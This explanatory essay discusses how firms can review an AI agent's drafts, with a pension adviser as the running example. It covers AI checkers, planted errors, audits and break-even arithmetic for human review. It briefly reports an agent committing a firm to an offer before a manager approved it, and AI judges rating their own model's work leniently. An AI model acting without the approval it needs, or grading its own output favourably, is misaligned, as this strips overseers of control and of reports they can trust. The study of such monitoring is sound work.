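Errors were also common when AI Consult showed green. Where its last rating of the diagnosis was green, physicians still found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits, compared with 46.2% where it was red. For treatment, the figures were 33.6% and 68.1%. For choosing tests, the colour was no guide to whether there was an error, because errors were about equally common under all three colours.

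### A second AI as checker

A firm can also have one AI system check another's draft before the adviser sees it. This works well for errors that are easy to define, such as wrong sums, citations that don't exist, and text that doesn't match the chart beside it. Professionals often miss such mismatches. A program also doesn't get tired. Anthropic's automatic check stopped many more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

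An AI checker may make the same mistakes as the system that wrote the draft. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain 50 serious errors and the checker catches 80% of the errors it can recognise. If it can recognise all 50, ten remain. But if 30 of them come from something that misleads both systems, such as an out-of-date note on the client's health, the checker catches 16 of the other 20 and leaves 34. An adviser who catches 60% of the errors without a checker would leave 20. If he stops looking because an AI has already checked the drafts, all 34 remain and his clients are worse off than without the checker. If he looks as carefully as before and still catches 60%, about 14 remain.

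A checker may also copy the work it is checking. Everett and colleagues told their system to analyse each case independently before considering the answers the doctor had pasted in. In a sample of 29 such cases, the system's own list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't seen a doctor's answers. Telling the system to be independent evidently isn't enough. It would be safer to have the checker reach its own answer from the client's file, without seeing the draft, and then show the adviser where the two differ.

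Korom and colleagues found a hint of another problem when they had two OpenAI models rate the clinic notes. The models agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, which is encouraging. But the models' ratings implied that AI Consult had reduced treatment errors by about 20%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The models may simply have been more consistent raters, but they may also have rated notes more favorably when another OpenAI model had helped to shape them. Using a different company's model as the checker should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar text can still miss the same errors.

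A checker that flags too many drafts causes alert fatigue. If it flags 60% of 100 wrong drafts and 20% of 900 correct ones, the adviser gets 240 warnings, 180 of them false. *Who Does What*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that forcing designs can worsen automation bias and mentions alert fatigue among physicians. Penda had this problem in testing, when a fault made red pop-ups trigger more red pop-ups.

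### What the employer can do

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure over-reliance in ordinary work. Radiologists have read old mammograms mixed in with their routine cases, which shows that a firm could plant errors discreetly. The firm needs a reliable way to withdraw a faulty draft before it reaches a client. It also needs many planted errors. If an adviser catches 14 out of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. For a team that catches 140 out of 200, the range is about 63% to 76%. A firm can therefore measure how well its review works overall long before it can fairly rank two advisers.

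Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, because people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain ten real errors, and the firm adds 100 faulty drafts, raising the share with errors from 1% to about 10%. If the laboratory figures for visual search applied, advisers would miss 16% of the real errors instead of 30%. The firm would pay for 100 extra reviews to catch one or two more real errors, which could be sensible for pension transfers but would not be for address changes.

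Audits of past approvals catch problems that planted errors can't, including one-sided judgment calls and advice that suits the firm's fees. A colleague takes a random sample of approved files, works out a recommendation from the client's documents without seeing the letter, and then compares that recommendation with the letter. The sample should include acceptances as well as overrides. If managers examine only overrides, advisers will learn to avoid audits by agreeing with the agent. The auditor also shouldn't earn anything from transfers.

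Mitchell and colleagues propose rotation policies, training in recognising fatigue, and procedures that preserve professional skill, but they haven't tested them. Rotation is plausible because attention fades quickly in monitoring work, but an adviser who moves to a different kind of file every week may not get to know any kind well. Regular work without AI could plausibly preserve skill, although the evidence on deskilling is mixed. Whether or not it does, it shows the firm how good its unaided advice is.

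Speed targets can undo the other measures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure strengthened the anchoring effect. An adviser with eight files to finish by five o'clock will probably write a hasty first view and then move toward the agent's answer. A firm could set separate time allowances for close and routine reviews, and leave files with planted errors out of the speed figures.

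### Monitoring people without teaching them to cheat

These methods all involve monitoring reviewers, and people change their behaviour when they know what their employer measures. Penda tracked how often each clinician ended a visit with an unresolved red alert. It gave clinicians their own score, told them how they ranked among colleagues, and offered coaching. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell from between 35% and 40% to 20%, while it stayed around 40% among clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. Treatment errors also fell by more in this period than in the first month. Penda had made the software faster in the meantime, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the rankings. The clinicians with the worst scores also got worse again towards the end.

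Clinicians could game a score like this, because AI Consult reads only the record. A clinician could clear an alert by recording an examination she hadn't done, though Korom and colleagues don't report that anyone did this. Even an honest clinician could do harm by aiming for a perfect score, since the experts in the later trial judged about 4% of red alerts to be unsafe or inappropriate. A target for agreeing with the AI penalises professionals for overriding it even when they should.

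Reading time is also a poor target. A firm can log how long each draft stays open, but an adviser can leave a draft open without reading it. Catching planted errors is harder to fake, though colleagues may warn each other or learn which kinds of error the firm usually plants. It helps to vary the errors, take them from real failures, and report results by team.

Closer monitoring can also make an already dull job unpleasant. In the grading workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, reviewers wanted a clear role, some insight into how the AI worked, a meaningful contribution and contact with other reviewers. An adviser will probably learn more from a missed error if he hears about it in a conversation with a colleague than if he finds it in his annual appraisal. He should also know in advance that the firm plants errors, even if he doesn't know where.

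### What would suit the pension adviser

The measures below run from the strongest evidence to the weakest.

| Measure | Evidence | Use for the pension adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Professional decides, AI checks | Two large studies in real clinics: better notes and fewer rated errors, no clear benefit to patients | On files he prepares himself |
| Answering first | Three experiments, two with doctors: fewer errors adopted, but some good advice lost | On every transfer, in brief |
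| Checkable reasoning and confidence ratings | Several experiments with mixed results | Links to exact passages, and a list of what the agent didn't verify |
| Second AI as checker | Indirect: good at defined errors, prone to copying | Works from the file, without the draft |
| Two competing cases | Indirect, partly discouraging | Only for choices such as the end date |
| Planted errors and audits | Good for measuring review, little evidence that they improve it | A few each month, reported by team |
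| Rotation and work without AI | Mostly proposals | One transfer in ten without the agent |

He shouldn't use all of these methods at once. When Ghosh and colleagues combined their two exercises on AI-written plans, the combination worked no better than the more effective exercise alone and may have worked worse.

In the earlier example, the adviser spent an average of 2 hours 36 minutes on a transfer with the agent and would have needed six hours alone. Suppose he takes ten minutes, while the agent works, to write down his provisional recommendation, his end date and what would change his mind. He spends another ten minutes reading two short cases for the end date and checking where a second AI reached a different answer. His average rises to 2 hours 56 minutes. If he also prepares one transfer in ten without the agent's draft, and has the agent look for mistakes afterwards, his average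 across all transfers is about 3 hours 15 minutes. He still saves nearly half the time he would need alone, and every file has a record of what he thought before he saw the agent's answer.

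## Whether professional review improves on the agent alone

Reviewing a draft is worth the time only if clients end up with better advice than the agent would have given alone. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (*JAMA*, August 2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that review by doctors may soon fail this test. They claim that once an AI system is consistently better than doctors, a doctor who stays involved to correct its errors will probably make the results worse. Two of the authors have a financial interest in the question. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), one runs a health AI company, and the other has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

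### The case for removing the reviewer

Applied to any profession, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent makes fewer mistakes than the professional.
2. The professional can't reliably tell the agent's mistakes from its successes.
3. So he spoils more good drafts than he repairs bad ones, and clients would do better without his review.

The evidence for the first premise is strongest in diagnosis. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. In another study they cite, a Microsoft system was right about four times as often as physicians, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies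 found physicians did as well as AI or better.

NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports a similar result with real patients' records. The researchers didn't think this result justified replacing doctors. One of them, Adam Rodman, doubted that the AI would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

The second premise is too strong as stated. When dermatologists using CORA disagreed with it and one side was right, the dermatologists usually ended up with the right answer. Chanda and colleagues interpret this as evidence that they relied on CORA selectively rather than always deferring to it. But partial skill at telling right drafts from wrong ones may not be enough for review to improve on the agent alone. If an agent is right 98 times in 100, a reviewer sees 49 right drafts for every wrong one, so even occasional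 doubts about right drafts can introduce more errors than the review corrects.

### A break-even test

Let *e* be the agent's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of right drafts that he wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)f$$

Review therefore reduces errors only if

$$ec > (1-e)f$$

In other words, the reviewer has to repair more drafts than he spoils. The reviewer in the earlier example of 1,000 drafts caught 40% of errors and overturned 3% of right drafts. He cuts a 10% error rate to 8.7%, but he raises a 2% error rate to about 4.1%. He breaks even when the agent's error rate is

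$$e = \frac{f}{c+f} = \frac{0.03}{0.43} \approx 7\%$$

A reviewer who is more cautious about overturning drafts can improve on a more accurate agent. If he overturns only 0.5% of correct drafts and catches only 30% of errors, he corrects as many errors as he introduces when the agent's error rate is about 1.6%. Teaching advisers to demand good evidence before they overturn a draft may therefore be more useful than making them more suspicious.

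The test assumes that every draft is either right or wrong, so it doesn't apply to judgment calls. It also assumes that *c* and *f* stay the same as the agent improves. But reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, though they may also overturn fewer right drafts as they come to trust the agent.

The most important assumption is that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose the agent gets 20 of 1,000 drafts wrong. The first reviewer repairs eight and spoils about 29, so clients receive about 21 more wrong letters than they would have without him. But if one of the eight would have done as much harm as 25 ordinary mistakes, he prevented the equivalent of 32 ordinary mistakes and added only about 29, so his review did more good than harm. A needless pension transfer could easily be that much worse than a misstated fee. Severity could also count against him, because one of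 the 29 drafts he spoils might contain the advice that mattered most.

A firm can estimate *c* by planting errors in drafts, and *f* by having a colleague check a sample of the drafts its advisers changed. The physicians who reviewed AMIE's drafts would have failed the test on diagnosis, because their edits introduced more diagnostic errors than they corrected.

### What the pooled experiments found

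The best-known evidence for removing the reviewer predates current models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary, to compare results across different tasks. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

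When people were better at a task than the AI, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

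Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October with 420 papers, nearly all of them new, on generative AI such as chatbots. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and trailed the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any one profession.

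These averages combine results from different ways of working together. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes another review, of 52 healthcare studies, in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed work to the other. An adviser who receives a finished draft from an agent is working in the second, less successful way.

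### Professionals, AI and both together

A legal study comes closest to testing human review of an agent's recommendations. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, an American court can rule for the other side by default, but it should first check that the paperwork meets certain requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases after 80 minutes of training. Half also saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with links to highlighted passages in the files.

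Students who used the assistant were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The differences were small and not statistically significant, but the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They were also about 26% faster than students without it.

In business and finance, *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) put 54 American professionals into simulated workdays that AI agents had also attempted. Twenty-one of them did eight tasks each, half with an assistant running on OpenAI's Astra 6. Software then checked whether they had done what the job required, such as getting approval before making a promise.

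| Study | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worledge and colleagues: legal requirements judged correctly | 88% | 93% | 94% |
| Chanda and colleagues: dermatology questions | 71% | 87.5% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues: diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 87% | 82–85% |
| Barres and colleagues: workplace checks passed | 40% | 70% | 60% |

The legal figures are averages over the seven requirements. The figure for CORA alone is calculated from Chanda and colleagues' counts, which also allow the break-even test. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 cases. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 31 of those (*c* was about 34%) and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where CORA was right (*f* was about 10%). The error rate therefore rose from 12.5% to 17.4%. Review at that standard would have helped only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time. However, the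 physicians had answered first, so many of the 67 errors came from keeping their own answer rather than from rejecting a draft they had been about to send.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between AI alone and doctors with AI was not statistically significant, and the score for AI alone came from only 30 responses. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether the doctors improved the AI's work or made it worse.

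The finance comparison is also imperfect. The assistant couldn't open spreadsheets or documents, a simulated day lasted at most an hour, and the participants did the work themselves rather than reviewing a finished draft. The participants completed 24% of workdays without failing a check, compared with 9% for Astra 6 alone, although they passed fewer checks overall. The researchers selected tasks that Astra 6 or one of three other models had failed at least once, which may have lowered Astra 6's score. The newer Astra 6.2 completed 54% of these workdays without failing a check.

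In a larger medical study, *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that a generalist might refer to a specialist. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they still scored below leading models working alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. Adding all of its recommendations to their plans would have produced higher scores than either the plans or GPT-5.4's advice received separately. The scoring was strict about omissions, which penalised physicians who wrote briefly. Even so, the physicians evidently knew things GPT-5.4 had missed, but lost that advantage by leaving out some of its good advice.

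The law students may have done better because a highlighted date in a court file usually settles whether a requirement is met, whereas a textbook passage still needs interpreting. They were also nearly as accurate as their assistant to begin with. But that assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and the students might not improve on a current model's work.

### Rare, severe errors

One argument against removing professional review is that an agent with a low average error rate may still make a few disastrous mistakes. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four specialised medical tools on 100 cases. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

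A good reviewer could improve on the agent by correcting these errors, but he has to catch them first. Over 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a critical test, and reviewers find omissions especially hard to notice. A firm that cites severe errors to justify review should plant severe omissions in its drafts and measure how many its advisers find. If they find few, the danger of severe errors is a reason to improve the agent or limit its use, but not to trust the review.

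Averages can also hide inconsistency. In Barres and colleagues' tests, Astra 6.2 completed 84% of tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 50% in all three. In two of three attempts at one task, the agent offered a new slot to a television advertiser whose show had lost its slot, before the sales manager had agreed. It tried to withdraw one of the offers, but the message had already gone out.

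More reasoning reduced agents' failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%. A better agent may therefore still promise or share things it shouldn't. This is a reason to require approval for messages that commit the firm to something, even if reviewing everything else adds little.

### Clients' values and someone to answer

Another reply is that clients want more than accuracy from a professional. A lawyer interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) argued that setting goals, weighing trade-offs and understanding a client's priorities are central to legal work and unsuited to automation. A pension adviser could say the same about helping a client choose between a secure income and an inheritance for her children.

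This is a good reason for a professional to talk to her, but a weaker reason for him to approve the draft afterwards, because by then the agent may have written a whole case around the wrong priority. A firm could test the reply by asking clients whether their letters reflect what they said they wanted, and comparing the answers for reviewed and unreviewed letters. It shouldn't assume the result, since professionals in the simulated workdays passed 56% of the checks that called for discretion and fairness, and the average agent passed 57%. Discretion about what to share or promise isn't the same as understanding a client, but one might expect people to have an advantage in both.

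Professional bodies also appeal to responsibility. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop" because doctors are delivering health care to people. Someone should answer for a patient's treatment or a client's pension, but a firm can answer for letters that nobody read individually, much as a manufacturer answers for goods that nobody inspected. The firm would need staff who could explain how the agent works and the money to compensate clients.

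A professional's signature adds little to an agent's advice if she can't check it, and signing may put her in a "moral crumple zone", where she is blamed for errors she had little power to prevent. Where the law requires a qualified person, as it does for British pension transfers, the firm must provide one whether or not the review improves the advice.

### Learning how the agent fails

Professionals who review an agent's drafts can learn its weaknesses and notice when an update makes it worse. A firm that stopped this review without replacing it might learn of a new fault only from complaints.

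But people learn little from approving every case if they hurry each review. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of about four minutes on a default-judgment request, and the court handles as many as 30,000 debt-collection requests a year. Worledge and colleagues asked trained assistants to examine 188 cases that the court had approved. Three people checked each case, spending an average of 14 minutes per examination. They found defects that should have prevented judgment in 4% of the cases. Another 10% should have resulted in a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

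The court was checking people's filings, but the same lesson probably applies to an AI agent's drafts. Corrections from routine review are also a biased sample of errors, because they include only those that a busy reviewer noticed.

### Auditing samples and handling exceptions

A firm could take a middle position by letting routine letters go out unread while its advisers audit a random sample and handle exceptions, which might include large sums, conflicting documents, seriously ill clients and anything irreversible. Wu and colleagues expect healthcare to move this way because clinicians can't keep up with reviewing every recommendation. Utah's prescription pilot is meant to end with doctors checking only a random sample of renewals.

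The same reviewing time can produce quite different results. Suppose a firm has 200 hours to review 1,000 letters before sending them, and 20 are wrong. If advisers spend 12 minutes on each letter, catch 40% of errors and overturn 3% of correct drafts, about 41 wrong letters go out. The firm could instead spend an hour on each of 100 exceptions and 100 letters chosen at random from the rest. Assume this closer review catches 80% of the errors in those 200 letters and overturns only 1% of the correct drafts among them.

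| Method | Wrong letters |
|---|---|
| No review | 20 |
| Twelve minutes on every letter | 41 |
| An hour on 200 letters, if the exceptions contain half the errors | 13 |
| An hour on 200 letters, if the exceptions contain a tenth of the errors | 19 |

The improvement depends mostly on how well the rules pick out risky cases. If the rules do no better than chance, the result is almost the same as with no review. Reviewing the random sample corrects few letters, but it can show the firm that its rules are missing errors.

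Sampling detects new faults slowly. Suppose the firm sends 100 letters a week and audits ten, and an update raises the agent's error rate from 1% to 5%. If auditors catch 80% of the errors they see, they have about an 80% chance of finding at least one within four weeks. By then around 20 wrong letters have gone out. One detected error would also be weak evidence that the error rate had risen, since the auditors had a 27% chance of finding at least one at the old rate. The firm should therefore audit more letters after every update, and use sampling mainly for advice it can still correct.

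A second AI could do some of the auditing if it has a written list of what the task requires. Without such a list, four of the five models that Barres and colleagues tested as judges missed more than half of the failed attempts, and three were more lenient towards their own model's work. With the list, Astra 6.2 agreed with the main grading model on 178 of 180 verdicts, though these covered different attempts from the ones judged without it. Professionals shouldn't audit their own work, because participants in the simulated workdays overestimated their scores by an average of 27 percentage points.

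Advisers who see only exceptions would lose practice on ordinary cases, which is the problem Bainbridge described in automated plants. Auditing the random sample would restore some of that practice, especially if advisers work out their own answers before opening the letters.

Any sensible rule would still require an adviser to review the pension transfer, because the client can't undo it. For routine letters, the firm could first review every draft and measure how many its advisers improve and how many they make worse. It could then review only a sample, starting with one type of letter and adding others one at a time, and return to full review if the audits found more errors than its advisers would have added.
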